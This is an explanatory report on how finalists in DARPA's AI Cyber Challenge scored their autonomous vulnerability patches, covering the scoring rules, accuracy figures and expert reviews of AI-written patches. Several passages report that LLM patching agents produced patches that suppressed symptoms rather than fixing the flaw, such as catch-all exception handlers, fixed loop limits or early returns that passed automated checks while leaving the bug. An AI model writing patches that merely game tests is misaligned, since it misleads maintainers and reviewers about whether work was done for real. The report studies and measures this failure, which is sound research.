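# How AI Cyber Challenge finalists described the reliability of their autonomous patches

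## What the competition counted as a good patch, and what a bad one cost

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a US government competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in software with no person involved. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. The programs worked on open-source software that banks, hospitals and public utilities depend on. Entrants called their programs cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), and all the finalists built theirs partly on large language models.

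Seven of 42 teams got through the 2024 semifinal. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company and one of the seven, reported that each finalist received $2 million to spend the next year improving its system. Three unscored practice rounds followed, then the scored final in summer 2025, which lasted about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest written partly by members of the winning team and of the company that organised it, reports that the final had 48 scored challenges. Each was a version of a real project written in C or Java, such as the download tool curl or the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities across the challenges. In 32 challenges, a system had six hours to examine one recent change to the code, and in the other 16 it had twelve hours to search the whole codebase.

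DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million for Team Atlanta and its system Atlantis, $3 million for Trail of Bits and Buttercup, and $1.5 million for the security company Theori and RoboDuck.

The organisers locked every team out of its own cloud account when the round opened, so nobody could look at a patch before the system submitted it. Each team had to decide in advance how sure its system should be before submitting anything, and write that into the code. The teams knew the scoring rules when they made this decision, and those rules explain much of what they later said about the reliability of their patches.

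### Proving that a flaw is real

Every scored challenge came in the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source projects by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs and watching for crashes. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), credits OSS-Fuzz with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. A short piece of code called a harness passes each input to the part of the program under test. Many dangerous errors do not crash a program by themselves. For example, a read just past the end of a block of memory may return whatever data is there. Developers therefore compile in a sanitizer, a checker that halts the program when such an error happens.

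A system proved that a flaw existed by submitting a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. The organisers ran the input themselves and rejected it if the crash did not recur. Hanging and running out of memory also counted as crashes, according to *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a memoir by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses, and identifies each one by the PoVs that trigger it. Teams earned no points for insecure code that no harness could reach.

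### How the organisers judged a patch

A patch is a file listing lines of source code to remove and lines to put in their place. Under the second version of the DARPA guide, which came out three weeks before the final, evaluation ran as follows:

1. The organisers applied the patch to the challenge's source code, by itself and never together with another patch.
2. They built the program and the harness from the result.
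3. They ran the functional tests, which are a project's own tests that its features still work after a change. The organisers could add tests of their own, and they did not promise the systems a way to run any of them.
4. After the deadline for the challenge, they ran the patched program on every PoV for the vulnerability in question, whether it came from the same team, a rival or the organisers. The patch had to stop all the crashes.

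Step 4 was new. In the semifinal, the organisers tested a patch against a single PoV, and a team could only submit patches for flaws that it had itself proved. The DARPA guide gives an invented example in which one vulnerability has five PoVs: one from team A, two from team B, one from team D and one from the organisers. Team C's patch would have to stop all five, although team C had found none of them. A patch could therefore fail even if it blocked every crash the team's system knew of. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), published during the practice rounds, predicted that this would favour patches that remove the cause of a flaw over patches that filter out one particular input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out that a PoV that got past a rival's patch also lowered the rival's accuracy.

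The test was more demanding when several teams had triggered the same flaw in different ways, because the patch was then tested against a more varied set of inputs. Some flaws were already in the real project before the contest, and the organisers may have had no PoV for them. If they had none and only one team found the flaw, that team's patch was tested only against inputs the team already had, so step 4 added little.

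The organisers also banned some ways of passing. A patch could not alter the harness, the functional tests or any code outside the challenge's language, and it could not hide the bug instead of fixing it. The guide gives the example of a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. A system could stop the crash by deleting every instruction that releases memory, but the program would then never release any of the memory it used. DARPA threatened disqualification for such patches, and for patches that only kept the sanitizer from detecting the error.

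The guide provided for human review after the round, and Kim and colleagues describe a manual assessment of patches for scoring. The published formula, however, has no grade for quality. Under it, a patch that kept the rules, passed the functional tests and stopped the known crashes earned its points whether or not it was semantically correct.

### Points and the accuracy multiplier

An accepted patch was worth 6 points when the challenge opened, falling steadily to 3 at the deadline. A PoV was worth 2, falling to 1. Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by the benefit to developers, since a patch fixes a problem that a PoV only demonstrates. A patch did not need a PoV from the same team. A system could submit a speculative patch, meaning one for a suspected vulnerability it had not triggered. That patch earned its full value if a PoV from a rival or the organisers showed that the flaw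 was real and the patch stopped it.

Teams could also earn points by submitting bundles, which state that some combination of a PoV, a patch and an outside bug report concerns the same vulnerability. The organisers sent out these reports during some challenges. Some were false, and correctly judging a report earned up to 1 point. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch added half their combined value, up to 4 points, and including an outside report could raise the bonus to 7. If the pairing was wrong, the bonus was deducted instead.

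The organisers added up a team's points on a challenge and then scaled the sum by the accuracy multiplier:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. It covers PoVs, patches, bundles and verdicts on bug reports, and the organisers worked it out afresh for every challenge, so a bad run on one project did no harm on the next. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes the scoring software. For patches, the guide comes to this:

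| What became of the patch | Points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped all known crashes for at least one vulnerability, passed the tests, and the organisers selected it | 6, falling to 3 | Counted as accurate |
| It did not apply, or the program no longer built | 0 | Counted as inaccurate |
| It fixed no known vulnerability | 0 | Counted as inaccurate |
| It worked, but the organisers selected another of the team's patches for the same bug | 0 | Counted as inaccurate |
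| It broke a rule, for instance by editing the harness | 0 | Counted as inaccurate |
| It built, but failed the functional tests | 0 | None |

The exemption in the last row matters most when reading the teams' accuracy figures. A patch that stopped a crash by breaking a feature scored nothing, but it did not count against the team's accuracy if the functional tests caught the damage. DARPA exempted these patches because developers in real projects routinely revise a proposed change after automated tests fail, and because a system might have had no means of running the tests itself. While the challenge was still open, a system could also ask the organisers' server for the result, repair the patch and send it again, losing only the points deducted for the extra time. Patch accuracy in this contest, the share of a team's counted patches that the organisers accepted, therefore leaves out attempts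 that failed the functional tests.

The rule on duplicates distorts the figure in the other direction. When two patches fixed the same bug, the organisers selected one and counted the other as inaccurate, even if both were sound. They preferred specific patches to sweeping ones, then the smallest set that fixed the most vulnerabilities, then the latest submission. A system that improved on its own earlier patch therefore had an inaccurate submission counted against it. The organisers did not penalise duplicate PoVs this way.

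A fuzzer often finds dozens of crashes caused by one mistake in the code, and a system that writes a patch for each crash will submit the same repair many times. lkmidas recalled "a whole lot of headaches" over this. The final ruling on duplicate patches came after the last practice round, and 42-b3yond-6ug then built two extra components, close to the deadline, to test each patch against the PoVs of other apparent bugs. If two patches each stopped the crashes the other was written to fix, the system treated them as duplicates and submitted only one.

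### What a wrong patch cost

Teams described the multiplier as a serious deterrent. Kim and colleagues wrote that false submissions "significantly degrade the overall score", and Theori (2025) said that faulty or duplicate patches reduced it. The formula penalizes at least the first few mistakes less than these descriptions suggest.

Take a system that finds one vulnerability and at once submits a PoV, a working patch and a correct bundle of the two. (This example is the author's own arithmetic, from the formulas in the guide.) It earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points from three accurate submissions. Suppose it also submits some wrong patches, without bundling them:

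| Wrong patches added | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.938 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 0.684 | 8.20 |

The first wrong patch loses a team about 0.05 points, while a correct patch submitted early earns 6. A guess is therefore worth submitting if it has even a 1 percent chance of being right. At the very end, when a correct patch earns only 3 points, it needs a chance of about 1.5 percent. The penalty for each wrong patch rises until the fifth, which loses about 0.55 points, and then falls. Even a patch that would be the fifth wrong one is worth submitting if it has a 10 percent chance of earning the full 6 points.

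A team with more accurate submissions on a challenge risked still less. For example, a team that had proved, patched and bundled two vulnerabilities would have 24 points from six accurate submissions, and one wrong patch would lower its score by a hundredth of a point.

By bundling a patch with a PoV, a system claimed that the patch fixed that particular crash, and the rules penalized a wrong claim much more heavily than a wrong patch by itself. Suppose a system has a fresh PoV worth 2 points and a patch for it that does not work. If it submits both without bundling them, it keeps 1.88 points. If it also bundles them, it loses 1 point for the false pairing and has two inaccurate submissions against one accurate one, which leaves it with 0.80 points.

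This was at least partly deliberate. According to the guide, the multiplier was meant to cancel any gain from inaccurate submissions, so that brute force would not help. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a compromise, because the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging teams from trying new techniques. An accuracy of 50 percent on a challenge therefore reduced the score by 6 percent, and an accuracy of 40 percent reduced it by 13 percent. The penalties for guessing in bulk could still add up. Over the whole final, the multiplier took 0.4 points from Team Atlanta and 16.3 from Theori, which had chosen to guess far more freely.

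Wrong patches would burden a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into an open-source project, more than the scoring reflects. The system in the table with nine wrong patches keeps more than two thirds of its points. A maintainer who received its output would have ten patches to read, with nothing to mark the good one, and might well stop before reaching it. The DARPA guide lists maintainers first among the people the scoring should serve, but the formula doesn't account for their time. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body for open-source security that advised the contest, now wants people to check proposed patches from such systems before any maintainer sees them.

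## How many patches were accepted, and how willing each team was to guess

Most of the accuracy figures that the finalists published measure the share of all their counted submissions, not just patches, that the organisers accepted. All three prize winners had lower accuracy for patches than for their submissions overall.

### The teams' figures and the competition data

After the awards, Trail of Bits wrote that Buttercup had found vulnerabilities "with 90% accuracy", and later in the same post that its accuracy was greater than 90 percent. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a talk from the day after the results, gives "~90%". The accuracy of Buttercup's patches was lower. Using the official competition database, Zhang and colleagues counted 24 patches from Trail of Bits and found 19 of them (79.2 percent) accurate.

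The 90 percent fits two other acceptance rates. The organisers accepted 28 of Buttercup's 31 PoVs, or 90.3 percent, and 67 of its 75 submissions of all kinds, or 89.3 percent, as calculated from the study's table. Carney gave the same overall figure in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the award ceremony. The organisers rejected one in five of Buttercup's patches, so anyone who took the 90 percent to describe patches would expect too few to be wrong, one in ten.

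Team Atlanta's blog post about the final gives overall accuracy as 91.27 percent for Team Atlanta and 44.4 percent for Theori. The study puts patch accuracy at 83.8 percent for Team Atlanta and 31.7 percent for Theori. Theori's post on RoboDuck gives no accuracy figure.

The fourth-placed team, from Texas A&M University, called itself All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain). On its website, Fuzzing Brain claims "high accuracy" and supports this with its verdicts on outside bug reports. More than 80 percent of those verdicts were right, but its patch accuracy was the lowest of the seven teams. The study counts 60 patches from Fuzzing Brain. The team's paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 14, so the other 46 patches failed.

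The table below lists the teams in order of final rank. The patch counts and patch accuracy come from the study, and the overall accuracy comes from DARPA's scoreboard. The author calculated the number of accepted patches.

| Team | Patches counted | Accepted | Patch accuracy | Overall accuracy | Patches without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | 89.3% | No |
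| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | 44.4% | Yes, after at least 45 minutes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | 53.8% | Yes, from halfway through a challenge |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 94.8% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 89.2% | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 42.9% | Yes, 30 minutes before the deadline |

The organisers accepted 99 of the 202 patches (49 percent). Four teams wrote patches only for crashes they could reproduce, and 64 of their 76 patches passed (84 percent). Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also submitted speculative patches, and 35 of their 126 total patches passed (28 percent).

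Some of these percentages rest on very few patches. One more accepted patch would have put Trail of Bits level with Team Atlanta. Shellphish, a team led from Arizona State University, had a perfect record over 11 patches, but a system whose patches are right 80 percent of the time would match that record about once in twelve tries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges Shellphish happened to patch.

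Members of Team Atlanta led the study, and the team helped to pay for it. Other authors belong to Fuzzing Brain, Lacrosse and Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. The remaining four teams shared material and gave interviews but have no authors on the paper. Qingxiao Xu, who analysed the inaccurate patches from all the teams, is a member of Fuzzing Brain, which had the most to gain from a kind explanation of them. Outside reviewers have also looked at the work, and Georgia Tech (2026) reported that it was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

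The ties cast more doubt on the study's explanations than on its counts, which can be checked against DARPA's scoreboard. Every team's official percentage is consistent with the number of accurate submissions implied by the study's table, such as 76 for Theori and 57 for Fuzzing Brain. But the total submissions sometimes differ: DARPA's percentages imply 171 for Theori, compared with about 145 in the study, and 106 for Fuzzing Brain, compared with about 116. The study leaves out duplicates, which could explain why its total is lower for Theori but not why it is higher for Fuzzing Brain. If patches made up the whole difference in both cases, Theori's patch accuracy would fall to about 22 percent and Fuzzing Brain's would rise to 28 percent. That would reverse the two teams' order, but both would still be far below the teams that required a PoV.

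Several teams often patched the same flaw, so the number of vulnerabilities fixed is much smaller than the number of accepted patches. In DARPA's first count, on Carney's slides, the seven systems together found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them (61 percent of the 70), averaging 45 minutes per patch. The semifinal field had patched 15 of 59. The later study gives a total of 63 known vulnerabilities. DARPA's slides cover 53 challenges, including five that the organisers did not score because they had no harness, and the seven extra vulnerabilities may have been in those five. The study's breakdown also implies that the systems patched 43, which is 68 percent of 63. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, with 11 patched, and the study reports 25, with 12 patched.

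### Patching without a proof

Team Atlanta said it relied on PoVs because they provided an oracle, a check that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Atlantis ran several patching agents on the same bug, which helps only if the system can then identify a good patch among their results. With a PoV, it could run the crashing input on each patched program and check whether it still crashed. Team Atlanta called patches that passed this test only "likely correct", and a speculative patch lacks even that evidence.

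Atlantis could write patches without a PoV, but the team left this feature off after debating it extensively and testing it on an internal benchmark. Trail of Bits, summarizing podcast interviews with all seven finalists, said the reason was the accuracy penalty. It called the summary a "best guess" because the teams had not yet seen each other's code.

A wrong patch barely lowered a system's score on a challenge where it had several accurate submissions, so the penalty gave Team Atlanta little reason to limit Atlantis's guesses. The team's blog post overstates the penalty. It gives multipliers of 0.9044 for Theori and 0.9999 for Team Atlanta, which the team calculated by putting each side's accuracy over the whole final into the formula. The rules applied the formula to each challenge separately, which took 7.2 percent of Theori's points rather than the 9.6 percent that the blog post implies.

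Guessing can also be useful because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, some flaws are easy to spot in the code but difficult to trigger. A system that requires a PoV will leave such a flaw unfixed, even if the repair is obvious. One challenge, a version of the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, had five similar flaws in different parts of one long function. Three systems, two of which normally required a PoV, fixed some of these flaws without one. After finding the mistake once, they corrected it wherever it recurred.

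Theori built RoboDuck around language models from the start, partly because it expected the system to improve automatically as the models did. The system first collected possible bugs from language models and from Infer, a program that looks for errors in source code without running it. About 99.9 percent of Infer's reports were false alarms. A language model scored every report for about a tenth of a cent each, and an agent then investigated the top 20 percent for about 50 cents each. RoboDuck sent the surviving reports to its PoV generator and its patch generator at the same time because, Theori said, this was faster. If a PoV turned up after the patch, the system tested the patch against it and started again if the crash persisted.

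According to Trail of Bits' summary, Theori developed a mathematical model and allowed up to two speculative patches, meaning patches for bugs without a PoV, for every patch backed by a PoV. lkmidas, recalling Theori's podcast interview, said roughly half the reports that passed Theori's filters were false alarms.

If a team used its whole allowance, and all its proven patches were right and all its guesses wrong, its patch accuracy would be 33 percent, a little above Theori's 31.7 percent. The team would still lose few points. On a challenge where its system had proved, patched and bundled one vulnerability, two wrong guesses would leave three accurate submissions out of five and take away 2.6 percent of the points. Theori lost 7.2 percent overall, so on some challenges RoboDuck must have made far more mistakes than the rule alone would produce.

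Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. They say the likely cause is that both systems wrote many patches in parallel and did too little to remove repeats. The study's counts exclude duplicates, but only a second working patch counted as a duplicate, so ten failed patches for one suspected bug would count as ten separate errors. Such repeats may account for much of the bursts. If so, the low percentages exaggerate how often the two systems were wrong on an ordinary project, though a maintainer whose project got one of the bursts would still receive many wrong patches.

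Theori's RoboDuck did much better when it had a PoV and matched a patch to it. The organisers accepted 16 of its 18 bundles of a PoV and a patch, compared with 27 of 28 from Team Atlanta and 18 of 18 from Trail of Bits. Across all seven teams, seven of the eight rejected bundles failed because the patch did not work. Theori's bundled patches therefore seem to have been nearly as dependable as its rivals', and most of its rejected patches must have been submitted outside these bundles.

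Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches made without a PoV. The slides from the award ceremony also list three unplanted Java flaws that systems patched without a PoV. These may be the same three patches, but the slides do not name a team. Team Atlanta was impressed and said it wanted to explore this kind of patching itself.

All three teams that guessed made their systems wait first, which gave a PoV time to appear. Theori's shortest wait was 45 minutes, at which point a correct patch was still worth at least 5.6 of the original 6 points. Fuzzing Brain started guessing at the halfway mark, when a correct patch was worth 4.5 points, and Lacrosse started half an hour before the deadline, when it was worth a little over 3. Theori also considered how well RoboDuck's proven patches had done so far, and Lacrosse had several language models vote on each patch.

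According to the team's conference talk, o2lab's *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, almost all of Fuzzing Brain's successful PoVs and patches came within 20 minutes. If that time is counted from when the challenge opened, the guessed patches it held back until halfway probably added only a few successes. The speakers said language models were already "super good" at finding and patching flaws, but that building a reliable system around them was "actually very hard".

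### One patch for several bugs

42-b3yond-6ug tried to protect its accuracy by submitting fewer patches. Trail of Bits described 42-b3yond-6ug's "super patches" as patches that each fix two or more bugs, even seemingly unrelated ones. This reduced the risk of submitting duplicates. Once an hour, 42-b3yond-6ug's system, BugBuster, looked for a small set of patches that would together stop every crash it had found. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish made similar calculations whenever a new PoV arrived.

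BugBuster earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Atlantis, but just 14.2 for patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low patch score to a bug in the part of the system that submitted patches. Trail of Bits earned 100.9 points for patches with far fewer accepted PoVs, which gives some idea of how many points the bug may have lost BugBuster. Before the results, lkmidas had written that finishing the submission components so close to the deadline was "a nightmare for testing". The team's 75 percent is based on only four patches, too few to judge the quality of its repairs or whether super patches were a good idea.

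### What the accuracy penalty decided

Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until the organisers applied the accuracy multiplier. The categories on DARPA's scoreboard add up to 227.0 points for Theori and 220.0 for Trail of Bits. The multiplier took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, leaving them at 210.7 and 219.4. If Theori had lost less than 7.6 points, it would have come second and won $1.5 million more than it did for third place.

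Before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits wrote that it believed accuracy was "a determining factor in our securing a second-place win". The scores support this, at least in comparison with Theori. They do not show that speculative patches kept Theori out of second place, because the organisers also rejected 21 of RoboDuck's 55 PoVs, which lowered the multiplier too. The three correct guesses may have been worth as much as 17 points before any bonus, though neither Team Atlanta nor DARPA gives their value. If they earned that much, RoboDuck would have finished with about 210 points without guessing, and would still have come third even with no penalty. If they earned nothing, guessing only lowered RoboDuck's score.

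Zhang and colleagues treat system crashes as more important than accuracy. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup showed no activity after the third and RoboDuck none after the fourth, while Atlantis scored in all seven and finished almost 80 percent ahead of Buttercup. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability, ran out of resources and crashed. In the second practice round, an overlong filename had stopped Trail of Bits' Buttercup after 3 of 18 challenges. In its talk on the final, Trail of Bits named accuracy and scoring across all tasks as the keys to its success. Accuracy did put Buttercup ahead of RoboDuck, but both stopped well before the end, and either might have come second easily if it had kept running.

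The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison because the organisers released nearly all the Java vulnerabilities in the first two phases, when most of the systems were still working. After penalties, Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points on Java, Theori 106.3 and Trail of Bits 63.8. Their scores for Java patches alone were 57.5, 49.8 and 26.7. Theori scored nearly twice as many points as Trail of Bits on Java patches, even after penalties for its wrong guesses.

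## Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

A program can check three things about a patch: whether the patched code compiles, whether the crashing input still causes a crash, and whether the project's functional tests still pass. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the part of Atlantis that wrote patches, calls a patch plausible if it passes all three. A semantically correct patch must also remove the underlying defect and leave the program's intended behaviour unchanged, and judging that still takes an expert reader.

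A PoV is one input that takes one route through the code, so a patch that passes it has only been shown to stop that input from causing a crash. A slightly longer input, or one that reaches the same code from elsewhere, might still crash the program. The patch may also have hidden the crash without fixing the error, or deleted the feature that contained the error. Functional tests catch some of these problems, but only where a developer wrote a test for the behaviour that the patch broke.

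For this reason, Team Atlanta called such patches only "likely correct". It gave two examples of patches that would stop a PoV without fixing the bug. The first puts a catch-all exception handler around the point where input enters a Java program. Java reports an error by throwing an exception, which ends the program unless some code catches it. With the handler in place, the faulty code still runs and fails, but the fuzzer doesn't detect the failure. The second recompiles a C program to use memory protections built into ARM processors, such as memory tagging. The PoV may then stop working, but the bug remains in the source code. Teams could not have submitted the second kind in the final, because AIxCC (2025) limited patches to C and Java source code and ran the PoVs only on x86 processors.

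### Reading the patches that passed

Zhang and colleagues tested how often plausible patches are wrong. They gave two reference patchers the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities and the inputs that triggered them. The patchers were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the agents Team Atlanta built for Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. The researchers ran each patcher three times and pooled the results. At least two security experts checked the verdict on each patch that passed the automatic checks.

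| Patcher | Vulnerabilities | Passed all automatic checks | Of those, semantically wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 63 | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval did better than the other patching agent on the automatic checks, but worse once experts had read the patches. Members of Team Atlanta did much of that reading, and MultiRetrieval is their own agent.

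The figures seem to count vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, since the study also lists 33 and 31 as the numbers of vulnerabilities each patcher could fix. If so, a patcher got credit for a vulnerability when any of its three runs produced a correct patch. A maintainer who received patches from a single run would probably find a larger share of them wrong.

Most of the correct patches were for simple flaws, such as a missing bounds check or a planted backdoor that only needed deleting. Zhang and colleagues sort the wrong ones into five kinds:

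- Some patches suppressed the symptom. Several flaws in the PDF library PDFBox made the program loop forever, and the patchers often added a fixed limit on the number of rounds without correcting what made the loop endless.
- Others were incomplete. Another PDFBox flaw let a malicious XML document make the parser fetch outside resources. One patch tightened the parser's settings but left out a critical one.
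- Some changed the program's behaviour. In the image library libavif, a patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion there depends on neighbouring pixels that the patch mishandled. The functional tests did not cover this.
- A few introduced new bugs. A patch to systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, removed an instruction that releases memory, so the program leaked memory instead.
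- The rest showed a lack of specialist knowledge. A network packet states its own length, and an attacker can make it state anything. Some patches to Wireshark relied on that number when they should have used the length that Wireshark had verified.

### How often the finalists' own patches were wrong

The range of 38 to 46 percent is the error rate of the two reference patchers, each working alone, not of any finalist's system. Georgia Tech stated it much more broadly in a news item, writing that "38% to 46% of AI-generated patches were semantically incorrect". The range is still relevant to Atlantis, because two of the ten agents Atlantis ran in the final were copies of MultiRetrieval, and one of those used Claude 3.7. The finalists' systems also fixed 16 vulnerabilities that the reference patchers could not.

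Zhang and colleagues write that the finalists mostly had lower rates of wrong patches. They cite the top two teams' patch accuracy in the competition, which implies that 16 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were wrong. These percentages measure how often the organisers rejected patches under the scoring rules, which is a different test from having experts read them.

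How much the two measures differ depends on how carefully the organisers read the patches. Kim and colleagues, the PatchIsland team, say that the organisers manually validated every patch. If the organisers rejected patches for bad semantics, acceptance is stronger evidence of correctness than the scoring formula suggests.

The PatchIsland paper also has the closest thing to an expert review of a finalist's patches. Atlantis submitted 42 patches, and the organisers confirmed 31. Kim and colleagues inspected the patches themselves and judged 31 correct and 11 plausible but wrong, an error rate of 26 percent. Zhang and colleagues' rate is lower, at 16 percent, because they counted only 37 of Atlantis's patches, apparently leaving out duplicates. Kim and colleagues already had the organisers' results and had lost some of their logs, so the matching totals are only weak evidence that either count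 is right.

The 11 wrong patches were very unevenly spread:

| Type of flaw | Plausible patches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Not planted | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The unplanted flaws were either genuine bugs in the projects or ones the organisers had accidentally introduced while planting others. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to functional tests. The organisers had tried to design good tests for the planted flaws, and the unplanted ones had none. Ordinary maintenance is much more like the second row of the table. Fourteen patches are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that Atlantis would be considerably less reliable on a project's own bugs than its results on planted flaws indicate.

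One of the wrong patches was for a crash in a Java method that reads JSON, a common data format. It caught the exception and returned an empty result, but left the fault in the parser. After the final, Team Atlanta had criticised catch-all exception handlers and written that its agents "carefully avoid such mitigations", but at least one of them used this narrower version.

Atlantis's patch for another unplanted flaw was as good as a developer's. A malformed PDF could make PDFBox loop through its list of pages forever, and the patch made the program keep track of the pages it had visited. Apart from one blank line, the patch is identical to the fix that PDFBox's maintainers merged. Somebody proposed that fix while the competition results were still under evaluation, and Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether it came from Atlantis.

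There appears to be no public count of finalists' patches that broke a working feature. Kim and colleagues do not separate patches that broke features from those that suppressed symptoms among their 11 cases, and the competition's accuracy figures leave out patches that failed the functional tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, DARPA has yet to release the underlying data.

### How the teams tried to catch wrong patches

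All seven systems rebuilt the program and reran at least one PoV before submitting a patch, and all but 42-b3yond-6ug's BugBuster ran the project's functional tests. Beyond that they differed, as Zhang and colleagues found from the code:

| Team | PoVs run while writing the patch | PoVs run before submission | Fuzzing of the patched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | All | None |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None |
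| Theori | All | All | None |
| Fuzzing Brain | 1 | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, speculative patches only |
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 5 minutes |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | All | All | None |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | None |

Running several PoVs exposes a patch that blocks only one route to the flaw. Fuzzing the patched program does the same with new inputs, so it can find routes that no PoV has taken. Neither method would detect wrong colours in a picture, because producing them does not crash the program.

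The study lists three systems that used a language model to judge patches, which could in principle catch such errors. Atlantis's judge assessed whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. Shellphish's system looked for superficial fixes, fixes an attacker could easily bypass, and side effects. Fuzzing Brain's did the same, but only for speculative patches.

It is unclear how much these defences helped. Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched code or had a language model review the patch. But Fuzzing Brain did all three to some extent and had the lowest patch accuracy, while Theori ran every PoV it had and was only slightly more accurate. Neither, however, had a PoV to run against its speculative patches. Nobody has switched the defences off one at a time to measure their effect, and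 the study lists this as a limitation.

Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes how Atlantis, the team's system, relied on ten copies of eight different agents, divided among four groups that worked in parallel. Within a group, the agents took turns until one produced a plausible patch. The team ruled out a majority vote because two correct patches for the same bug can look completely different, so Atlantis used the first plausible patch it received.

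This rule favours speed, and some of the fastest agents were fast because they deleted a function or made it return early. Such patches pass when a project has few tests. Team Atlanta therefore ordered each queue so that the agents that had made the fewest plausible but wrong patches in its trials went first. The prompts also told agents not to remove features to get around a bug and not to catch exceptions too broadly. A central controller then tested each patch again with the organisers' own scripts. Team Atlanta considered this retest more reliable than the prompts. It guards well against mistakes in an agent's own testing, but it repeats the same kind of check, so a plausible but wrong patch will usually pass both times.

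The team's best-known figure for PatchIsland also counts plausible patches, whether or not they are semantically correct. In an internal test on 92 planted vulnerabilities from the competition's challenges, with PoVs supplied, PatchIsland repaired 84 (91 percent) by this measure. Kim and colleagues report 57 for Buttercup and 16 for RoboDuck. MultiRetrieval alone also reached 84 when given five runs, but experts in the other study had rejected nearly half of its plausible patches.

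The comparison with the other teams is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues had to separate those teams' patching components from the systems around them, and they acknowledge that this may have changed how the components worked. RoboDuck had 20 patches accepted in the final, where it had to find the flaws itself, so its score of 16 when given the PoVs probably understates its patching ability.

In the competition, Atlantis patched 31 of the 43 vulnerabilities it found, or 72 percent. Three of the 12 it didn't patch were in systemd, where a broken file link stopped PatchIsland from starting.

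Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use "correct" for what Kim and colleagues call plausible. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, they counted a patch as correct if the PoV no longer worked and the functional tests passed. They tested several designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the contest. By that standard, Claude Code repaired 16 and the best of the specialised patchers repaired 13, but these results don't show how many of the patches an expert would have approved.

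### Newer models

In February 2026, members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, gave the same 63 vulnerabilities to newer coding agents. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers ten combinations of four agents and five models, all with default settings. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and saw the error messages from failed attempts. The team read all 630 resulting patches, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

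| Patcher | Vulnerabilities correctly fixed, of 63 | Share of plausible patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 33 | about 62% |
| Weakest combination (2026) | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best combination (2026) | about 45 | about 80% |

The team ran each combination only once because of the reading involved, so differences of two or three patches between the 2026 combinations could be chance. The improvement since 2025 is better supported because the older result pools three runs, though the newer agents had only one each. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, and the clearest gain came from replacing Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

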